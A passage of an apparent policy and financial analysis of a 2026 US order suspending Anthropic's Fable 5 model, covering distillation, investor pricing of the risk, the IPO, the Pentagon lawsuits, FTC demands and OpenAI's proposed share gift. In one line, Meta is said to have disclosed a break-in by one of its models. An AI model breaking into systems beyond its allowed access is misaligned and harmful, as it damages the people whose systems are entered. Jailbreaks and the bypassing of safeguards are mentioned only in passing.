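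K3's uneven results also fit the distillation theory. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model was so weak at exploits. This is plausible because American developers block or divert many cybersecurity requests, so a rival who copies their models' answers would collect plenty of ordinary code but few attacks. Three months later, however, K3.1 Pro had closed much of that gap, which Moonshot attributes to more training of its own. This is some evidence that distillation is one factor among several.

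The gap narrowed by two or three months between 2025 and mid-2026, according to AISI's figures. If distillation caused all of that narrowing, stopping it might restore those months, and perhaps more if distillation had already made the earlier gap smaller. Two extra months would be valuable to a defender repairing software.

Keeping foreigners out would not necessarily stop distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve China, but Chinese developers got their models' answers anyway. Another Reuters review, described by TechRadar, covered more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in which military researchers used output from American models to train defence systems. Someone who can open a false account in Singapore can probably open one in Chicago. The June order did stop anyone from distilling Fable 5 for almost nineteen days, but only because nobody could use the model.

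Limits on chips might slow Chinese substitutes more than limits on access to models. Constantin reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. If that is true, Moonshot's substitute for American models depended partly on American hardware, which is harder to copy than a model's outputs.

### What customers have done

China is the longest-running example of how excluded users respond. DW reports that Chinese businesses, government services and consumer devices now widely use domestic models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. Users in this large market did eventually find substitutes, and Chinese suppliers now compete with American companies abroad. But few other countries could do the same, because China had skilled engineers and a huge home market. Its government would also probably have favoured domestic models even if American ones had been available.

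The effect of the June order is much harder to judge. Kahn wrote in early July that it had made potential customers realize that relying on American models for anything essential might be unwise. He found this view especially common in Europe and said that many more American companies were also talking about open models. He gave no figures, and talking about alternatives doesn't show that customers have switched. A bank could test an alternative for a month and still send nearly all its work to Claude.

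Anthropic's own accounts are better evidence, and they show no sign that customers left in large numbers. The company took in about $16.9 billion from July to September, more than in the first half of the year.

Such fast growth could hide losses. If foreign customers still paid about a third of the total, they would have spent about $5.6 billion in those three months. If the order had driven away 5% of that spending, the loss would be about $280 million, or less than 2% of the quarter's revenue, which is too little to notice in the total. Large organisations also take a long time to change suppliers. A ministry that decided in June to leave Claude might not sign a new contract until 2027.

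Other common measures would miss much of the switching. Ramp, an American corporate card company, tracks which AI services its customers pay for, but those customers are American businesses. A company in Milan that downloads Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and runs it on its own machines pays Zhipu nothing and may not appear in any spending data.

New contracts at Mistral would be better evidence of substitution, since it is the European supplier with the most to gain from distrust of Washington. But a contract would count only if it were new business that would otherwise have gone to an American company. European companies already had reasons to buy from Mistral before Lutnick's letter in June. HSBC, for example, announced a multi-year agreement with it six months earlier, in December 2025. Some of the contracts Mistral signs after June would therefore have happened without the letter.

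The same goes for Chinese models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported on 20 July that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. This is actual use, which is stronger evidence than stated plans. But these developers are American, so a limit on foreigners did not target them, and some must have started before the order. They probably chose the models for their quality and price.

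A researcher could estimate the effect of the order by comparing foreign companies with similar American ones. Suppose the share using an open-weight model rose from 10% to 16% among the foreign companies between May and December, and from 10% to 14% among the American ones. Better and cheaper models would have attracted both groups about equally, so the extra two percentage points would be a rough estimate of the effect of fearing another cut-off. The estimate would probably be too low, because American companies also lost Fable 5 and may have started looking for alternatives.

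A simple comparison of the months before and after June would be almost worthless for measuring the order's effect, because GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out within five weeks of it. Price alone could explain a lot of switching. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated 28 cents for DeepSeek's V4-Pro on the cybersecurity tasks that both models always solved. A company with work that either model could do would have had a strong reason to switch even if Lutnick had never written to Anthropic.

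## How investors price the risk of government restriction

Anthropic's revenue kept growing after the June order, but investors who buy its shares are paying mostly for future sales. In late May 2026, two weeks before the order, private investors valued the company at $965 billion. That was around 20 times its annual revenue, which was then running at about $47 billion, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. By July the annual rate had reached $65 billion, which Morningstar puts at about a third of Anthropic's projections for 2028.

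Those projections therefore total nearly $200 billion. If foreign customers still bring in about a third of revenue in 2028, as Eastmoney reported for 2025, they will account for about $65 billion, as much as all Anthropic's customers were paying in July. If a government closed foreign markets, investors would lose a large part of the expected revenue they had paid for.

A developer's share price also depends on how long its flagship model stays on sale. A developer can charge most for a model while rivals have nothing as good, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 at twice the price of Opus. If Fable 5's lead lasts five months, roughly the time Moonshot needed to match Mythos 5, 19 days off the market use up an eighth of it. A three-month ban would use up more than half. Anthropic can't make up for the lost time by selling the model for longer, because by then customers can buy something similar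 for less.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a product brings in 30% of a company's revenue and a government order takes that product off sale for 19 days. The company loses about 1.6% of its annual revenue, because 19 days is 5.2% of a year. Suppose also that investors see a 5% chance that the company will permanently lose markets that bring in 40% of its revenue. If the company's value is proportional to its revenue, that risk lowers its value by 2% (5% of 40%).

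The first result is a share of one year's revenue and the second is a share of the whole company's value, so they can't be compared directly even though the numbers are similar. For a company priced at 20 times revenue, losing 1.6% of a year's revenue lowers its value by less than 0.1%. The small chance of a permanent loss therefore costs investors about 25 times as much as the outage.

Anthropic's accounts can replace some of the made-up numbers. The company took in $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, Rijo reports, or about $127 million a day. If Fable 5 had been earning 30% of that, 19 days without it would have cost Anthropic about $720 million. But many customers could have switched to Opus 4.8, which cost half as much. If every customer had switched and used it as heavily, the loss would have been about $360 million. For comparison, Anthropic estimated that its own price cuts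 reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra.

The 30% is also surely too high for a model that had been on sale for three days. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* argues that customers can't become dependent on a product in three days, and that two readings of annualised revenue months apart can't isolate what the suspension cost. The quarterly accounts don't isolate that loss either. Of the quarters Anthropic disclosed, only the second, which included most of the outage, showed an operating profit. Growth then slowed from 144% to 47%, but few companies could more than double their sales in two consecutive quarters, even without a government order.

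The estimate for a permanent loss uses the foreign share of about one third instead of the 40%. A 5% chance of losing that share lowers the company's value by about 1.7%, or $16 billion at the May valuation. The 5% is still a guess, and an order changes it more than any other number in the estimate. An investor who put the chance at 1% before 12 June and 5% afterwards should have cut the valuation by about $13 billion, even if the outage itself had cost nothing.

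Assuming that value is proportional to revenue probably understates the loss, because most of Anthropic's costs don't fall when customers leave. A company with $100 of revenue that spends $15 on serving customers and $60 on fixed costs makes a profit of $25. If it loses a third of its revenue, it takes in $67, spends $10 on serving customers and still has $60 of fixed costs, so it loses $3. If that lasted, the shares might be worth almost nothing, and a 5% chance of it would reduce the company's value by nearly 5%.

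Anthropic has large fixed costs. About half of its $895 billion in computing commitments falls due before 2031, while customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue at the end of September, according to Sacra.

But Anthropic could give some of the freed computing capacity to American customers. It was so short of capacity in the third quarter that it spent $5 billion on short-term computing at higher prices, which helped turn the previous quarter's profit into a $567 million loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If it had lost its foreign customers that summer, it could have rented less of this expensive capacity. The 5% risk therefore realistically costs between 1.7% and 5% of the company's value, or $16 billion to $48 billion.

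### FutureSearch's forecasts

FutureSearch, a company that sells a forecasting tool, tried to measure the effect of the order while it was still in force. It had already built a financial model of Anthropic that ran to May 2027. On 18 June it updated the whole model and compared the new results with the old ones. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) reports both sets of results, along with new estimates made after Lutnick lifted the order. An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.

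| Forecast | Before the order | 18 June | After the lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value 90 days after the IPO, median | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |
| The same, low end | $750 billion | $627 billion | About $720 billion |
| Date of the IPO, median | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | November 2026 |
| The same, late end | May 2027 | April 2028 | Some time in 2027 |
| Chance of an IPO before 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% | Not given |

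These are forecasts, not market prices at which anyone had to buy or sell. FutureSearch saw a one-in-ten chance of a value below $627 billion, the low end of its range.

FutureSearch expected Anthropic to lose almost no ordinary business. Its median forecast for the company's annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, partly because Claude Code runs on models the order did not cover. It worried more about disclosure. Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice, and regulators might ask for another round of changes to that part of the S-1, which alone could delay the share sale past the end of the year.

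The median is only the middle outcome, so it can hold steady while a bad outcome becomes much more likely. FutureSearch raised the chance of its worst scenario, in which friction with the government becomes permanent and the best models stay restricted, from 10% to 22%, taking those 12 points from its most favourable scenario. If Anthropic were worth, say, $400 billion less in the worst scenario than in the best one, this change would lower its average value across the scenarios by $48 billion, or more than 4% of the company's value. Investors pay for the average, so the change should matter to them even if the median does not move.

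The comparison has a weakness because both the order and SpaceX's stock market listing, at $1.77 trillion, came between the two forecasts. FutureSearch says its median rose because of the listing. The top of its range also rose, from $1.60 trillion to $1.84 trillion. FutureSearch attributes the drop in the bottom of the range to the order, which is plausible, but this is a judgement it can't prove with the model.

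FutureSearch had predicted that lifting the order would undo most of the damage, and the low end of its new forecast regained about three quarters of what it had lost. FutureSearch did not restore the rest because the government had shown that it could impose such an order. Its forecasts have held up fairly well so far. Fable 5 came back three weeks earlier than the June median forecast, and Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than forecast. But these outcomes are little evidence of whether the low end is accurate, because it describes what happens when things go badly.

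One actual market price came from Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange where traders could bet on Anthropic's value before its shares were on sale. The contract fell by about 4% to $1,627 within minutes of the news of the restrictions, according to Oninvest. Within days it was back at about $1,711, slightly above its starting price. By then Anthropic's head of international business had said in Seoul that the restrictions might end "within a few days".

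A 4% fall is within the range in the worked example, but the match is weak evidence. FeedBagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown* puts the total of open bets at $8.6 million, so a single large trader could have moved the price. Analysts expressed more concern than the traders' response suggested. "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk," the cloud-computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that week.

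### What Anthropic told investors in its S-1

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Those pages contain nearly 70,000 words, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's filing (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic says that its models may fall under the Export Administration Regulations, including the limits on releases to foreigners inside the United States, and, in limited cases, under the State Department's rules on arms exports. The company also describes the June order and warns that similar restrictions could recur, last longer or cover more models.

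The word "may" leaves open whether a prompt sent from Berlin counts as an export. Anthropic has good reason to be cautious. If it had told investors that export law did not apply to its service and a court later disagreed, shareholders could sue it for misleading them.

Anthropic also admits that its compliance measures have not always worked. It has voluntarily disclosed violations, and outsiders have bypassed its controls. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, at least twice the cost of the June outage in the worked example. Some of these customers are presumably Americans breaking unrelated rules, but Anthropic could lose some of this revenue if officials made it check foreign users more strictly, even if they banned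 no models.

In its warnings about China, Anthropic describes how it could lose money by being either too strict or too lax. Washington might forbid it to serve customers with links to China, and Beijing might restrict American models in return, which would shrink its market. But if Anthropic fails to keep foreign states out, or seems to, it could face penalties and a damaged reputation. As an example, it cites its conclusion in September 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Zhou points out that this attribution is Anthropic's own.

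Anthropic also told investors that strict rules in the United States could let developers in less regulated countries move faster. This warning is in tension with Amodei's call for the government to have the power to block releases, but a company can support a rule and still have a duty to warn its shareholders about how it might hurt the business.

In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The company said it might face investigations, enforcement that similar rivals escape, or worse treatment when its staff apply for visas. It also listed the possible return of export controls and its lawsuit over the Pentagon's security label. It still expects to keep supporting political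 groups and speaking out on AI policy.

Shareholders who dislike that decision can do little about it. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic generally elects most of the board. If Amodei again refuses an official's request to withdraw a model, other shareholders can sell their shares, but they can't overrule him. Their risk therefore depends on his relations with the US government as well as on what the government does.

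Deccan Chronicle notes that companies routinely warn about changes in policy. Lawyers write these warnings to prevent lawsuits, and their length doesn't indicate how likely the events are. Anthropic's warning about export controls deserves more weight than most because the event has already happened once. The company said that further measures of this kind could cause it "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But it gave no probability for a second order, and investors need that probability to price the risk.

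### The November share sale

On 10 November Anthropic offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) values the company at $916 billion to $1.02 trillion based on the number of shares that would exist after the sale, and at as much as $1.24 trillion if stock options and shares promised to employees are included. The lowest figure was slightly below the private valuation from May.

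Demand was stronger than that. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83, above the top of the range, and the offering raised about $81 billion, the most on record. The shares rose 17% on their first day, 19 November. Based on Bot Mutiny's share counts, the company was then worth about $1.3 trillion, or about $1.5 trillion including options and promised shares.

Buyers can take a risk seriously and still buy if the price is low enough, so the sale doesn't show that investors thought the June order didn't matter. If the danger of another order had taken 3% off the price, the shares would have sold at $83 instead of about $85.60, and nobody could have detected the discount. Counting the options and promised shares changes the company's value by far more than 3%.

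Other factors were also pushing up Anthropic's share price. Sacra estimates that the company's annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. Investors had already raised their valuation of Anthropic from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May. When a company's value more than doubles in three months, its share price can keep rising even if a serious new risk reduces what investors would otherwise pay.

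The absence of another such order between July and November is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the true chance of one were 20% a year, which most investors would find alarming, there would still have been a 91% chance of five months without one. Investors who took comfort from those months may still have faced a substantial risk.

Some large investors may worry less than Anthropic does about government restrictions because they also own shares in its competitors. If an order hit only Anthropic and its customers moved to rivals such as Gemini, a pension fund with shares in Google and Microsoft would recover part of its loss. The fund would have no such protection if a rule kept every American developer out of foreign markets, and Google's and Microsoft's shares would probably fall too.

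The share price also reflects only shareholders' losses. If a hospital in Lyon can't get Mythos 5, it may suffer a break-in, but Anthropic loses only that hospital's fees. Even a perfectly accurate price would therefore be little help in judging whether a restriction is good policy.

Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, a second order would give better evidence than the first. If the shares fell 6% on the news while those of similar companies fell 1%, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of what investors thought the order had cost the company. The estimate would still be imperfect because some investors might have expected the order and sold earlier.

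### What OpenAI's investors can see

OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March, when it raised $122 billion, according to TechCrunch figures relayed by the website anintent. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's valuation passed OpenAI's for the first time in May. Some analysts thought the first company to list would have a decisive advantage because investors might not be willing to fund two such large sales, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. If they were right, an order that delayed one company's sale would have helped the other considerably.

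The public knows much less about OpenAI's finances. Its audited results for 2025 became public through the writer Ed Zitron, not a securities filing, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion. The leaked accounts don't contain the warnings that a public S-1 must include. Until OpenAI files one, outsiders can't check what it tells investors about requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6.

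That delay probably cost OpenAI little. If the new models would have added 10% to its revenue, going thirteen days without that increase would have cost it about 0.4% of a year's revenue, or some $47 million at the 2025 level.

A long dispute with the government could hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic if it delayed a share sale. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, so it could have waited. If OpenAI were still losing money at the 2025 rate, a six-month delay would mean finding about $10 billion elsewhere. The money it raised in March would cover that, but a company that expects to keep raising money has a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials who could delay its next sale. Investors may see OpenAI's talks about giving the government a stake as a way to do that.

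Investors in the companies that back AI developers also carry some of the risk of restriction. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so a restriction on OpenAI's sales could also reduce Microsoft's. Rijo reports that Amazon earned more from its Anthropic stake in one quarter of early 2026 than from its advertising business. Amazon's shareholders therefore had a large financial interest in Fable 5 when the company's chief executive told the White House about the jailbreak.

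## Whether governments treat companies evenly, and how companies bargain

When Anthropic took Fable 5 offline on 12 June 2026, OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same software flaws. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, and in February the president had called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Many people therefore suspected that the Commerce Department had singled out the company for reasons unrelated to Fable 5.

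Every developer has a stake in whether officials acted because the model was dangerous or because they wanted to punish a critic. A company can protect itself in the first case by making safer models, but in the second only by keeping quiet.

### Danger or retaliation?

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, written within days of the order, said it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to "crush a company" they disliked.

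| Question | If officials feared the model | If they were punishing a critic | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do rivals with similar models face limits? | Yes | No | GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, but OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| When does the order end? | When the company repairs the flaw | When the company stops criticising officials | After 18 days, in return for a new classifier and promises about testing and reporting |
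| Do officials give evidence of the danger? | Yes, at least to the company | Little or none | Anthropic received only verbal evidence |
| What do officials complain about? | The model | The company's views | Mostly the model and the company's refusal to withdraw it |

The limits on GPT-5.6 are the best evidence that officials were worried about the models. An administration trying to favour OpenAI over Anthropic would be unlikely to have delayed OpenAI's newest product. Officials may have wanted to look even-handed after two weeks of criticism, but in both cases they cited hacking ability at the level of Mythos. According to Transformer, an official had also told Axios that Fable 5 should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. The order ended roughly on that schedule.

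The lack of evidence and the reaction of Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, both point the other way, though haste would also explain the lack of evidence. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that two days after the order, Hegseth posted that the Pentagon had thrown Anthropic out "forever" and that "Every passing day proves why that was the right move". But Hegseth runs a different department, and he could welcome the order without having caused it.

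A third explanation, that officials may have feared both models but punished only the company that refused their request, fits the record better than the other two. OpenAI agreed to a limited release and received no order, while Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5 and received one within hours. In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described the June order in much this way. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's model was already on sale and OpenAI's was not. A better test would be a case in which OpenAI refused a similar request.

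### The Pentagon dispute

The charge of retaliation rests mostly on an earlier dispute. The fullest account of it is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, since Anthropic could not see what the military did with the model.

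In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's case is stronger than its later conduct suggests, because an elected government has a better claim than a supplier to decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Michael also said that in one meeting Anthropic expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception, which no commander would want to do in the middle of an operation.

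On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either label the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

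The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the Pentagon, so Hegseth's ban, taken literally, would have stopped them from reselling Claude to anyone, in the United States or abroad. Such resellers had brought in nearly half of Anthropic's sales the year before. The dispute over military contracts could therefore have cost Anthropic more foreign business than the export order did.

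Agencies began to comply within hours. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was dropping Claude, and offices in the Commerce Department removed it too. Bessent and Commerce were central to the June order three months later.

Hegseth signed the formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 3 March. This designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products someone could use to spy on or sabotage military systems. He took his reasons from a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic a "hostile" party. The day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

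The designation also hurt Anthropic's business outside the Pentagon. More than a hundred corporate customers asked Anthropic what it meant for them, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

### Two courts, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the designation challenged there. The judges weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the burden of managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

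Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. To prove retaliation, a company must show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without that speech. Lin found that the government had not proved this. The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for two years and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance. It first raised a supply chain risk after the dispute had reached the newspapers. Michael's memo listed the company's hostility "through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

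The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. Its only remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin noted that officials were meanwhile discussing how to use Mythos, which made little sense if they thought its maker was a saboteur. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, and that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond. But she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

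The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes much of the opinion. Lin's case concerned a law about an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. The D.C. Circuit considered a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that this risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it had no remote kill switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

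The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law required deliberate subversion. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. A refused contract term is enough to explain why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, which is roughly what the D.C. Circuit had to judge. It does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army could not use it. Lin's explanation that officials wanted to make an example of a critic is much more convincing for those measures.

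For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other business remain unlawful unless a higher court reverses Lin's ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse (2026), *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Even if Anthropic wins, it might not regain the Pentagon's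 business. According to Stan, Michael has said that the company's return is not up for discussion.

Neither court considered the export order. Lin's findings make retaliation in June more believable, since the same administration had retaliated against the same company a few months earlier. But under the test she applied, Anthropic would have had a weaker case against Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He could have cited the Amazon report as a reason unconnected with speech, and the limits on GPT-5.6 as a sign that he would have acted anyway. Relations had also improved by June. Amodei had what the company called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House in April, and the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos.

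### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is a second agency whose treatment of the two companies can be compared. On 14 October it sent both Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. A source told Axios that each demand ran to more than 50 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

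*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that on 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic published its S-1 the same day, so the news reached investors just as the company began asking them for money. The timing may look like coincidence or hostility, depending on the reader's view of the administration. The FTC said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios had reported 11 days earlier, citing an anonymous source, that the agency planned to make top AI executives testify.

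So far the inquiry is fairly weak evidence that officials treat Anthropic and OpenAI alike when both have had similar accidents, because sending two companies the same questions takes the FTC almost no effort. Any penalties will be better evidence. The inquiry also may not be even across the industry. Meta had disclosed by August a break-in by one of its models, but Axios named only Anthropic and OpenAI as recipients of the October document demands.

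### What companies offer the government

A company that depends on foreign customers needs officials' goodwill, and it has several ways to seek it.

Advance notice of a release is probably the least burdensome concession a company can make. If officials object before the launch, the company delays a product nobody uses yet and avoids a shutdown like the one in June. But a 30-day review uses up about a fifth of a five-month lead over rivals, unless the company can run its own tests during the same weeks. The company also has to reveal its plans to officials who talk to its competitors.

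Early access to a model gives officials a reason to want the company that made it to stay in business. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it, and helped secure critical software at no charge to national security customers. This cooperation helped Anthropic in court, where Lin cited it as evidence that the government did not really fear the company. But early access takes staff time and computing power, and it shows officials exactly what the model can do. That won Anthropic meetings at the White House in April, but by June officials were citing Mythos's abilities as a reason to restrict Fable 5.

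Anthropic got Fable 5 back on sale partly by making promises about future models. The bargain was lopsided because the company accepted duties that cover models it hasn't built yet, while Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic faces what economists call a hold-up problem. It has already committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, so officials know it can't walk away when they ask for new terms.

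A published standard would make the exchange fairer. In early July Kahn described reports that officials and the leading developers were working on voluntary standards for cybersecurity. A company that met them could expect the government not to object to a release. The developers might get better terms by negotiating together, because officials who deal with each company separately can press one to match what its rival conceded. But the developers don't seem to trust each other enough. Kahn noted that Anthropic had left OpenAI out of the first group drafting its scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

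Defence contracts bring in little money. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than the company earned in an average day in the summer of 2026. The larger benefits are security clearances, allies inside the Pentagon and the confidence of other customers. In return, the company gives up some control over how the military uses its model. Since the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it also risks being labelled a threat to national security if it refuses a later demand. A company that refuses a demand also has to expect that a rival will accept it. OpenAI gained from Anthropic's refusal, announcing its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge, told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater".

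Lobbying can change the rules for everyone, but rivals then benefit without paying for it. Technology trade associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case, as Clearinghouse records, because their members feared the same treatment. A company can instead lobby for itself, by flattering officials or avoiding subjects that annoy them. Kahn thinks there is an argument that Anthropic could have avoided the June crisis with a different political strategy. That may be true, but that strategy would have meant giving up some freedom to criticise the government. Asking for regulation can also cause trouble. In his October interview, Michael questioned the motives of companies that ask the government to stop them, suggesting that they want to keep rivals from getting there first.

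### OpenAI's proposed gift of shares

OpenAI has discussed offering the government part of the company. Chen (2026), in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*, described talks on 6 June, before the order against Anthropic. On 2 July the Financial Times reported a more specific plan under which each leading American AI company would give 5% of its shares to a public fund. OpenAI's 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. The fund might resemble Alaska's, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) adds that the talks were at an early stage, the plan would probably need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether OpenAI's rivals supported it.

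Altman says the public should share in the profits from AI. Kahn adds that the gift of shares might also improve the company's relations with this administration and later ones, and might head off Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to take as much as 50% of AI companies' shares. If the gift cut the chance of losing 50% by ten percentage points, it would save shareholders 5% of the company on average, the same as it costs them. The gift looks expensive as protection against export orders alone. In the earlier worked example for Anthropic, a 5% chance of permanently losing all foreign customers cost shareholders between 1.7% and 5% of the company's value, and a gift of shares would not remove that risk entirely.

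The talks evidently did not win OpenAI an exemption. Less than three weeks after they became public, the company was limiting GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved.

A government that owned the shares would have a conflict of interest. Abdullahi (2026) also raised this problem in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. Suppose the government owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic. An order that drove Anthropic's foreign customers to OpenAI and raised OpenAI's value by $50 billion would earn the public fund $2.5 billion. An equally justified order against OpenAI might cost the fund as much. These sums are tiny compared with the federal budget, so few officials would act for the money. But a president who had promised voters a dividend would be reluctant to announce an order that reduced it.

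If the government owned 5% of every leading developer, it would have a financial reason to protect them all, but none to prefer one over another. Officials might hesitate to restrict foreign sales of a dangerous model, and they might be too quick to restrict Chinese open-weight models or a new American competitor outside the fund. A company that declined to contribute would also stand out, and would be unsure how officials would treat its next release.

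Foreign customers might also object. A French ministry that worries about American control of ChatGPT would worry more if the US government owned part of OpenAI. The company could then lose some of the foreign sales it was trying to protect.

Congress could reduce the conflict by giving the fund non-voting shares and independent managers, and by requiring whoever restricts a model to publish the reasons. Some conflict would remain as long as the president appoints the people who run export control and takes credit for the dividend. The government already has a similar conflict with chips. It bought 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, and the Commerce Department decides whether chipmakers may sell advanced chips to China.

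### Amazon's double role

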